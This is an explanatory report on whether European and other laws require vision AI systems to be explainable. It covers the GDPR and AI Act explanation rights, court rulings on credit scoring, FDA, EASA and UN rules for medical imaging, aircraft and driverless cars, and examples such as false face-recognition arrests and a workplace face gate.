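The arrests are largely consistent with her view. Fargo had no policy. Jacksonville Beach had one that described search results as only leads but, according to the ACLU, did not specify what evidence an officer must gather before seeking a warrant. Florence had a clearer rule, that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, but Kilmer allegedly ignored it. Written policies therefore need someone to enforce them, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking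 it enough, makes them harder for officers to follow. Detroit and Indiana have gone further and forbid arrests based only on a search and a line-up, a rule that a supervisor can enforce by reading the file.

The system's inner workings would matter more in a lawsuit against the manufacturer. Lipps and Dillon have sued cities and officials, but not the company that made the software. A plaintiff who sued the company would have to show that a defect caused the false match and that the company could have avoided it, for instance by training on more faces like the plaintiff's. Error rates could show that the software does worse on such faces. To show why, and whether the same cause produced the false match, an expert would need the weights, the training data, and methods that can trace a single match back to them.

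## Does European law require a vision model to be explainable?

Two European Union laws give people the right to ask, without first going to court, why a system decided against them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers organisations that process personal data, including photographs of recognisable faces. The AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. Both laws require explanations, but neither requires anyone to understand the inner workings of a network. In 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled much of what an explanation under the GDPR must contain.

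### What the GDPR entitles people to know

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a lender's software refusing an online application. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, which include biometric data used to identify someone, are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

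Article 13 also requires an organisation that collects data from someone to tell them about any such automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 14 requires the same when the data come from elsewhere. Under Article 15, the person can request this information at any time, including after a decision. None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71 does. Recitals form part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the law but which creates no rights by itself.

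Goodman and Flaxman started the dispute over these provisions in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an explanation should at a minimum show how the input features relate to the prediction, for example which features played the largest role.

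Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR contains no such right. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from the reasons for a single decision. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects the data, before any decision has been made, so "the logic involved" can only mean the system's general workings there, and Article 15 uses the same words. They also noted that the European Parliament had wanted the binding safeguards to include an explanation of the decision, but the final compromise moved it to the preamble.

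Selbst and Powles answered the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. The drafting history is good evidence of what the negotiators were willing to write into the articles. But a right to contest is little use to people who cannot find out what to contest, and the Court of Justice later gave this concern more weight.

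### Two rulings about credit scores

The first ruling, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender does not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells face matches to customers who act on them without much thought.

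In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. In February 2025 the court held that Article 15 entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to her data to reach that rating. The ruling gives a basis in a binding article to the right that Wachter and her co-authors found only in the preamble.

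The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, and the complexity of the calculation does not relieve the company of this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed much the same in 2017 and called it a counterfactual explanation. For example, a lender might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

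A company cannot refuse the request just by citing a trade secret either. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule, like one in Austria, that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

A useful counterfactual is harder to give for an image. Tiny changes to many pixels can reverse a network's output without visibly changing the picture, so a person who fails a face check can't use the fact that she would have passed if 300 pixels had been slightly darker. A useful counterfactual changes something she can recognise, such as her glasses, the lighting or the age of the reference photo. The organisation running the check can find such changes by testing the system with altered photographs, without examining the network's internal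 workings.

The Court of Justice came closest to rejecting a model for its opacity in *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about air passenger data. The directive let authorities compare passengers' records with criteria fixed in advance. The court held that authorities therefore could not use self-learning systems that change their criteria without human review. It added that if nobody can understand why such a program flagged a passenger, she may lose her right to an effective remedy in court. The ruling interprets one directive and does not apply directly to cameras, but a lawyer challenging an opaque vision system used by border police would probably start with it.

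### Which vision systems are high-risk

A vision system can fall into the AI Act's high-risk category in two ways. The first is through a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, policing and border control. The list includes software that monitors students for cheating during exams and software that ranks job applicants from their video interviews. Its first point covers three kinds of biometric system: remote identification, which identifies people without their active involvement; categorisation by sensitive traits such as ethnicity; and emotion recognition. For some systems in these areas, a provider can avoid the high-risk category by documenting that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The Act also bans some uses, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or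 safety reasons.

A model is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale. Much of the software that reads X-rays qualifies. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the rules of those sectors. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved machinery into the same group and clarified what a safety component is. A camera that stops a robot arm when a hand comes near is a safety component, but one that only sorts fruit by colour is not, unless its failure would endanger someone.

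Annex III exempts biometric verification, a one-to-one comparison whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The usual example is unlocking a phone with a face. Remote identification carries more risk because it searches among many people and can identify some who never asked to be checked.

### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 13*, the European Commission's online edition). The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, foreseeable risks and the measures for human oversight.

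Several other items are conditional. The instructions must describe the system's technical means of providing information to explain its output "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". A provider whose model offers no explanations could argue that the first requirement does not apply, but the instructions must always state the system's accuracy.

The duty to make the output interpretable has no such condition, so most of the legal uncertainty concerns that duty. Suppose a camera system matches a passer-by to someone on a watchlist with a score of 0.91. On a narrow reading, an operator can interpret this output if she knows what the score measures, where the threshold is and how often alerts at that level are wrong. On a broader reading, she also needs to know which features of the two faces produced the score. The wording allows both readings, but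 it ties the required degree of transparency to the duties of the provider and deployer. An operator can follow instructions, monitor the system and overrule it without knowing which features the network compared.

The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to the general transparency duty, the two items on explaining and interpreting output, and the oversight measures. Article 13 does not name a technique, though a provider may well choose an attribution map for these purposes. It also does not entitle the person in front of the camera to anything, since the instructions go to the deployer.

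### Human oversight and the second pair of eyes

Article 14 requires the provider to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. The article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" for interpreting the output, and these would include heatmaps if the system has them. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Experiments can test whether such people catch the system's errors.

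As a further safeguard, a deployer of remote biometric identification may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one false match in twenty-five. But the same likeness may mislead both people, so the true rate would probably be between one in twenty-five and one in five.

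In policing, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law may waive the two-person check as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained. A separate provision still forbids the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a match, which is roughly the rule that the officers in the American cases allegedly broke.

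### The right to an explanation, and when it begins

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask the deployer for an explanation when a decision about them is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the model's logic.

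The article excludes systems in the second point of Annex III, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, describes as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. EU or national law may add exceptions. Because the article covers only Annex III, a patient cannot use it to ask why a medical device misread her X-ray.

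Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that the GDPR may limit its practical effect. Article 86 should still add something where a person signs off on the decision, because it covers any decision based on an AI system's output, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Court of Justice found a similar purpose in the GDPR, and judges may well read Article 86 in the same way.

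The July 2026 amendments postponed the duties in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, so it still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Austrian social ministry had given consumers the same date in *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), before the amendments.

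| Vision system | Why it is high-risk | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Article 86 covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that compares a crowd with a watchlist | Annex III, biometrics | 2 December 2027 | Yes, if a decision seriously affects someone |
| Software that flags cheating in exams | Annex III, education | 2 December 2027 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Camera that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic | Annex III, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | No |
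| X-ray software that needs an independent assessment | Annex I, medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Face unlock on a phone | It is not | Never | No |

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It refers to high-risk systems, but Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The amended Article 111 also limits the Act's reach. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts the deployer of every Annex III system in use today from Article 86 as well, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

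There is also a case for the earlier date, because lawmakers listed the sections they wanted to postpone and left out Chapter IX. In the Official Journal of the European Union, they justify the delay by the lack of standards and national authorities, but a deployer needs neither to tell someone what part a system played in a decision. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point, so for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a request. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendments took effect, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

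The same transitional rule will keep some systems outside Article 13 for years. If a company sells the first unit of a face recognition camera in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. If the company retrains the network, the exemption will depend on whether that counts as a significant change, since new weights can alter how the camera behaves without changing any visible part.

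### The missing standards

Engineers need more concrete criteria to test for phrases such as "sufficiently transparent", and the Act leaves these to harmonised standards. The standards are voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including transparency and human oversight, by April 2025. Their joint committee addressed both, along with logging, in a draft called prEN 18229-1.

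Work on the standards fell behind. The July 2026 amendments, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, cite this as a main reason for the new dates, along with the delay in setting up national authorities. The amendments also require the Commission to have supporting measures in place in good time, and the Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. For now, providers have no harmonised standard for deciding whether a watchlist camera should show its operator a heatmap, an error rate or both, and must justify their own choice.

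### An employee locked out by a face check

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in Britain, lost access to Uber Eats in 2021 after its software failed to match his selfies to his profile photo. He claimed that the technology discriminated against Black people, and he settled in 2024 without a ruling. His case fell under British law, but a hypothetical case can show what EU law would offer.

A warehouse gate compares a worker's face with the photo on her staff record and opens if the similarity is at least 0.80. She scores 0.71 three times in a row. The system blocks her card and the payroll software deducts a day's wages, without anyone reviewing the case.

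The GDPR may have prohibited the employer from using the gate, because it processes biometric data to identify people. Consent is rarely freely given when an employer asks for it, so the employer would need another legal basis, such as a specific law. If the gate is unlawful, she doesn't need an explanation of her score to win.

If it is lawful, Article 15 entitles her to her own data, which should include both photographs and the scores, and to an account of how the gate used them. A ten-minute delay would hardly count as a significant effect, but losing wages or the job could. The employer might answer that a supervisor confirms every deduction. Uber made a similar defence after cutting off drivers for suspected fraud, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in 2023 because the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

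The AI Act may not apply to the gate, since a one-to-one check falls outside the biometrics point of Annex III. But the employment point covers systems intended for decisions on dismissal or for monitoring workers' behaviour. If the provider sold the gate only as a door lock and the employer uses its results to dismiss people, the employer has probably changed the gate's purpose, made it high-risk and legally become its provider. The original provider then has to hand over technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. Under the amended Article 25, though, it does not have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system, and the employer would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

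| Who asks | Whom | For what | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Employer | Her photographs and scores | The GDPR applies |
| Employee | Employer | How the gate reached its result, human review, a chance to contest | The decision is solely automated and significant |
| Employee | Employer | The gate's role and the main elements of the decision | The gate is high-risk, Article 86 is in effect and the GDPR does not already give her this |
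| Employer | Provider | Accuracy, limits and guidance on interpreting the score | The gate is high-risk, from 2 December 2027 |
| Employer | Provider | Help in answering her GDPR request | The provider processes her data on the employer's behalf |
| Provider | Employer | Use according to the instructions, stored logs, reports of risks and incidents | The gate is high-risk, from 2 December 2027 |
| Provider | Its own suppliers | Information and technical access, by written agreement | The same |

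The employee has no claim against the provider under Article 13 or Article 86. She may have one under the GDPR if the provider decides for itself why and how to use her data, and after the SCHUFA ruling the provider could also count as having made the decision.

If the employer sent her an attribution map with her forehead and glasses in red, this would not meet the standard of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because the map would not show that the gate compared her with a photo from 2017, that the threshold was 0.80 or that nobody reviewed the result. The employer could explain all this in a few sentences, without any interpretability research. If it tried a new reference photo and the score rose to 0.86, it could also give her the kind of counterfactual that the judges suggested. The map might help to find one, since red on the glasses is a reason to try again without them, but it would take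 the second attempt to show whether they affected the score.

She would also benefit from knowing how often the gate rejects genuine employees. If it wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of genuine attempts and 1,000 employees use it once a day, it locks out five of them daily, or 100 over twenty working days. If one impostor tries in that time and the gate stops him, only one of the 101 rejections is of an impostor. An employer who treats a rejection as a sign of fraud will therefore nearly always be wrong.

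The map is more likely to count towards the provider's duties. If the gate produces maps, Article 13 requires the instructions to describe this function, and a guard could use the maps as one of the interpretation tools in Article 14. Under Article 86, the employer would have to explain that the gate's score led to the blocked card and the lost wages, and a map does not show that connection.

### Does the Act demand full understanding?

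The AI Act does not require a full understanding of the model, though some technical papers present the Act as requiring one. Article 13 is about interpreting the output, Article 14 about relevant capacities and limitations, and Article 86 about the system's role and the main elements of a decision. *COMiX* (2025), by Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, is one of these papers. It proposes an image classifier that explains its answers by linking regions of a picture to similar regions in training images. A method like this may be useful, but the Act does not require it.

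The idea that European law requires explainability may go back to an early draft. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a system. A person can learn these from tests, and the final version replaced "fully" with "properly". In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers use all available technical means to make the output interpretable, and that users know in general how the system works so that they can explain its decisions to the people affected. The final Article 13 includes neither requirement.

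Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues examined the draft AI Act in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* (2023), using software that monitors online exams as their example. They concluded that the draft neither required explainability techniques nor banned black-box systems, and relied instead on documentation and human oversight. Later changes have not made the wording stricter on this point. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is consistent with their conclusion, because a complete description of a network would be unintelligible and would therefore fail the court's test.

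Still, a company may sometimes be unable to give the required explanation without studying its model. The gate's owner can describe its simple procedure. But when software scores job applicants from video interviews, an applicant who asks which of her data counted will learn little from being told that it was the video. She needs to know whether her words, her accent or the lamp behind her lowered the score, and the company may not know this itself. It could find out by changing one of these at a time and rescoring the video, or by searching the network for concepts that represent them. If it does neither, it cannot tell her which principles it actually applied, and the Court of Justice has already ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining them.

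## What do the regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars ask for?

Safety regulators judge a vision model before it is used to read a patient's scan or guide an aircraft to a runway, whereas courts and data protection authorities examine decisions that someone already disputes. A safety regulator can demand test results, evidence of how the manufacturer built the model, monitoring after release, or an account of how the model reaches its outputs. The regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars all ask for tests, but they differ considerably on the other three. Europe's aviation agency asks for explanation most directly. American medical law has a clause that favours software that shows its reasons, but the clause does not cover software that analyses images.

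### An exemption that imaging software cannot use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from that category, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To be excluded, the software must work with ordinary medical information and support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them. Software that fails any one criterion is a device, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Clinical Decision Support CDS Guide*.

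The requirement to show the basis for a recommendation favors interpretable programs. For example, a program might read a diabetic patient's record and recommend an eye examination because her blood sugar is high and her last examination was three years ago. Her doctor can check both facts and the guideline that links them to the recommendation. If the program returned only a risk score, it would probably count as a device. The manufacturer does not have to explain the full mechanism, however. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended a plain-language description of the program's method, its data and its validation results, which a manufacturer can write without examining any weights.

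Another criterion for the exemption excludes vision models altogether. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the requirement that the software not "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image". A program that examines a photograph of the same patient's retina is therefore a device, even if it marks every haemorrhage it counted and the doctor can verify each one. Its manufacturer cannot earn the exemption by making the model readable, and device status does not require the manufacturer to explain the model, so the clause gives developers of imaging software no reason to work on interpretability.

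The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced the 2022 guidance in January but could not change the statute. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that he expects little effect on traditional radiology software, because anything that analyses images directly still counts as a device. A language model that works from a radiologist's written findings has a better chance of exemption because it does not analyse the image itself.

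### What the FDA wants to know about an imaging model

Most imaging software reaches the American market by a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a vision model, the main evidence is usually a study of its accuracy on images that experts have labelled.

In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles. They define transparency as the degree to which a manufacturer clearly communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". Logic means how the device reached an output, and explainability means the degree to which a person can understand that logic. The principles also ask manufacturers to report known biases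 and gaps in the data, and to give users information when they need it in their work. Because the principles ask for logic only "when available", a manufacturer can follow them with a network that nobody understands, as long as it is open about the network's performance and limits.

The FDA gives more detailed advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft covering what manufacturers should submit and how they should design and maintain AI-enabled devices. It suggests a model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limitations. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA put the final version on the "B-List" of its planned guidance, which holds topics it will take up if resources allow.

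*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on updates. It lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original application, such as retraining the model on images from a new scanner, together with the tests that each change must pass. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, so the FDA in effect accepts weights that don't exist yet, based on a test protocol.

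### What one public summary discloses

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA reviewed it through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device. The FDA's public summary of that decision contains the following.

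| Topic | What the summary discloses |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Detecting more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Camera | One named model |
| Study | 900 participants at ten primary care sites, 819 of them with results fit for analysis |
| Diseased patients detected | 173 of 198 (87.4 per cent) |
| Healthy patients cleared | 556 of 621 (89.5 per cent) |
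| Possible outputs | Refer to a specialist, test again in twelve months, or image quality too low |
| Software | A program in the clinic sends the photographs to a server, which checks their quality and looks for disease |
| Inner workings | No account of which features of a photograph lead to a result |

The system missed 25 diseased patients and referred 65 people who did not have the condition, so about 27 per cent of its 238 referrals were unnecessary. A clinic can use these figures for planning, but the summary does not describe what kind of retina the system tends to get wrong.

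The design is more readable than the summary suggests. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, who reported the trial in 2018, describe separate detectors for the signs that an eye doctor looks for, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a further algorithm that combines their results. This resembles a concept bottleneck model, but the clinic receives only the final recommendation. The FDA's conditions for this type of device require documentation that fully characterises the algorithms, so a manufacturer can explain its model to the regulator without explaining it to anyone else.

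Public summaries have often given little detail even about performance. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. For 126 of them, the manufacturers reported only retrospective studies, which use images collected in the past, and for 93 they reported no evaluation at more than one site. This is a serious weakness when accuracy is the main evidence, because if the test images come from the same hospital as the training images, a shortcut such as the hospital's mark will raise the score.

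### Two sets of European rules for one device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts products by risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The manufacturer must show that the software performs reliably for its stated purpose, manage its risks, evaluate it clinically and keep collecting evidence after release. The regulation does not mention AI or require anyone to explain a network.

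The public can learn less about medical devices in Europe than in the United States. The EU regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which excludes most imaging software. Van Leeuwen and colleagues examined 100 AI products for radiology on sale in Europe in 2021 and found no peer-reviewed study of efficacy for 64 of them.

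From August 2028, the AI Act will add a requirement that the deployer of such software be able to interpret its output. For the maker of an X-ray model, this will be the first European rule to address interpretability directly. The amendments of July 2026 also let the European Commission lift duties in the AI Act where a sector's own law contains equivalent AI-specific requirements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission must adopt the act that clarifies these rules by 2 August 2028, the day the duties begin. The device regulation has no AI-specific requirements, so it does not yet contain an equivalent to the duty on interpretable output.

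In December 2025, the Commission proposed a larger change that would leave medical devices to their own sector's rules, as the AI Act does with cars and aircraft. The July amendments did this only for machinery. If lawmakers accept the proposal for devices, whether an X-ray model's output must be interpretable will depend on what they write into device law.

### A network that looks for runways

Aviation authorities have traditionally approved software under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which has engineers link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers can easily trace a neural network's code this way, but not its learned weights, because no weight corresponds to a requirement such as "find the runway in haze".

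The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company, worked on this problem in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). Their example was a camera system that guides an aircraft to a landing. For each image, a network returns the positions of the runway's four corners and the probability that a runway is in view. Conventional software then combines the results over many images. A second report in 2021 covered the later steps of the process and the role of explainability, and added a network that spots other aircraft.

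The reports replace tracing with "learning assurance", a planned set of actions to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on new data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, which turns the diagram into a W.

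| Step | What it involves for the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Set the accuracy needed and the operational design domain: the types of runway, distances, approach angles, weather and light in which the system may operate |
| Data management | Collect images that cover this domain, check their labels, and keep training, validation and test images apart |
| Learning management | Choose the architecture, error measure and training settings, and record the reasons |
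| Training | Train candidate models and compare them on the validation images |
| Learning verification | Measure the chosen model on the test images, and examine where it fails |
| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's processor, for instance by storing its weights less precisely |
| Inference verification | Check that the converted model still meets its requirements and runs fast enough |
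| Final verification | Confirm independently that the data were adequate, then test the complete system against its requirements |

Verification depends on a statistical argument that leads from the tested images to future ones. Let $E_{\text{test}}$ be the share of $n$ independent test images on which the model fails, and $E$ its true failure rate in the domain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives

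$$P(E > E_{\text{test}} + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If the developer wants to be 99.9 per cent sure that the true rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one, then $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the right-hand side must be 0.001. Solving for $n$ gives $\ln(1000)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 34,500 images. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point requires a hundred times as many images.

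Those images must be independent, which is difficult with video. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 3,600 in a two-minute approach, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. The images must also come from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, so a test set from July is weak evidence of how the network will perform in snow. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing the network alone cannot demonstrate that, so the system around it has to provide the remaining assurance, for example through a comparison with satellite navigation or a pilot who can take over.

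### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA's 2024 guidance describes explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. It separates the needs of people who develop, certify or investigate a system from those of people who use it in flight.

Engineers need to find faults that don't show up in the test score. For instance, an attribution map might show that the network relies on the access roads beside most of the runways in its training images. The engineers could then collect images of runways without access roads. Investigators need recorded images and outputs to reconstruct what the system did before an accident.

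A pilot on final approach has no time to study a heatmap, but if the system outlined the detected runway on the camera picture, she could see at once whether the outline fits. The system could also warn her not to rely on it when haze has taken it outside the conditions it was designed for. Neither the outline nor the warning shows how the network found the runway. EASA's idea of explainability for pilots is therefore partly about good display design, and a manufacturer may be able to satisfy it without understanding the network any better.

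EASA is now turning these ideas into rules. According to EASA's contents page, its trustworthiness guidelines list explainability among the new concepts for data-driven AI, alongside learning assurance, the operational domain and human-AI cooperation. The agency published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have, and that the assurance a developer must provide also depends on how a failure would affect safety.

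The proposal is a general framework, open to comment for three months. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025). Until the agency completes both steps, the developer of a runway detector has detailed proposals to work from but no final list of the explanations it must supply.

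### The safety case for a driverless car

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulation adopted its first global rules for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and they take the same approach.

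The rules cover systems that drive without constant supervision, including those that may ask a person to take over, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, lists what this involves. The manufacturer must have a safety management system with regular audits, and must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. It must also define where and in what conditions the vehicle may drive, monitor the vehicles after release, report dangerous events to the authorities and install a data recorder.

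The draft set no numerical thresholds. For instance, it stated that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", without giving a permitted rate. One reason to avoid a simple pass mark is the amount of driving needed to test it statistically. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it kills no more often than American drivers do. That would take 100 cars driving day and night more than twelve years, and if the network were retrained, the earlier miles might no longer count.

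One branch of a safety case might begin with the claim that the car reliably detects pedestrians at night. The manufacturer divides this into claims about street lighting, clothing and distance, supports each with tests, and argues that its simulated pedestrians resemble real ones closely enough. Interpretability research could add useful evidence, such as a study showing that the detector does not depend on the painted stripes of a crossing. But neither Sidley's account nor the list in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, includes a duty to explain how a network reaches its outputs. The information that the manufacturer provides with the data recorder explains how to interpret the recordings, not how the network works.

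Investigators can still learn a great deal from records. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. The software discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Investigators could discover this without interpreting a network because the software passed named intermediate results from one part to the next. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking would leave no such labels in its records, so interpretability methods would be much more useful to investigators.

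An obvious weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A regulator must therefore be able to challenge the argument, which is hard for machine learning. Approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to establish an informal working group*, a document from the UN forum. The resulting group has until June 2027 to submit formal guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

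The rules will also take time to apply to cars on the road. One version is a template that countries such as the United States may put into national law. The other is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

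### How the three compare

| | Medical imaging | Aircraft (EASA's approach) | Automated driving (UN rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test performance | Main evidence, usually accuracy on labelled images | Required, within a defined domain and with statistical support | Required in simulation, on tracks and on roads, without a numerical pass mark |
| Process evidence | Quality and risk management, agreed plans for updates | Main evidence, through learning assurance | Main evidence, through audits and the safety case |
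| Monitoring after release | Reports of harm in the US, a wider surveillance plan in the EU | Recording and continuing safety assessment | Monitoring, reports to authorities and a data recorder |
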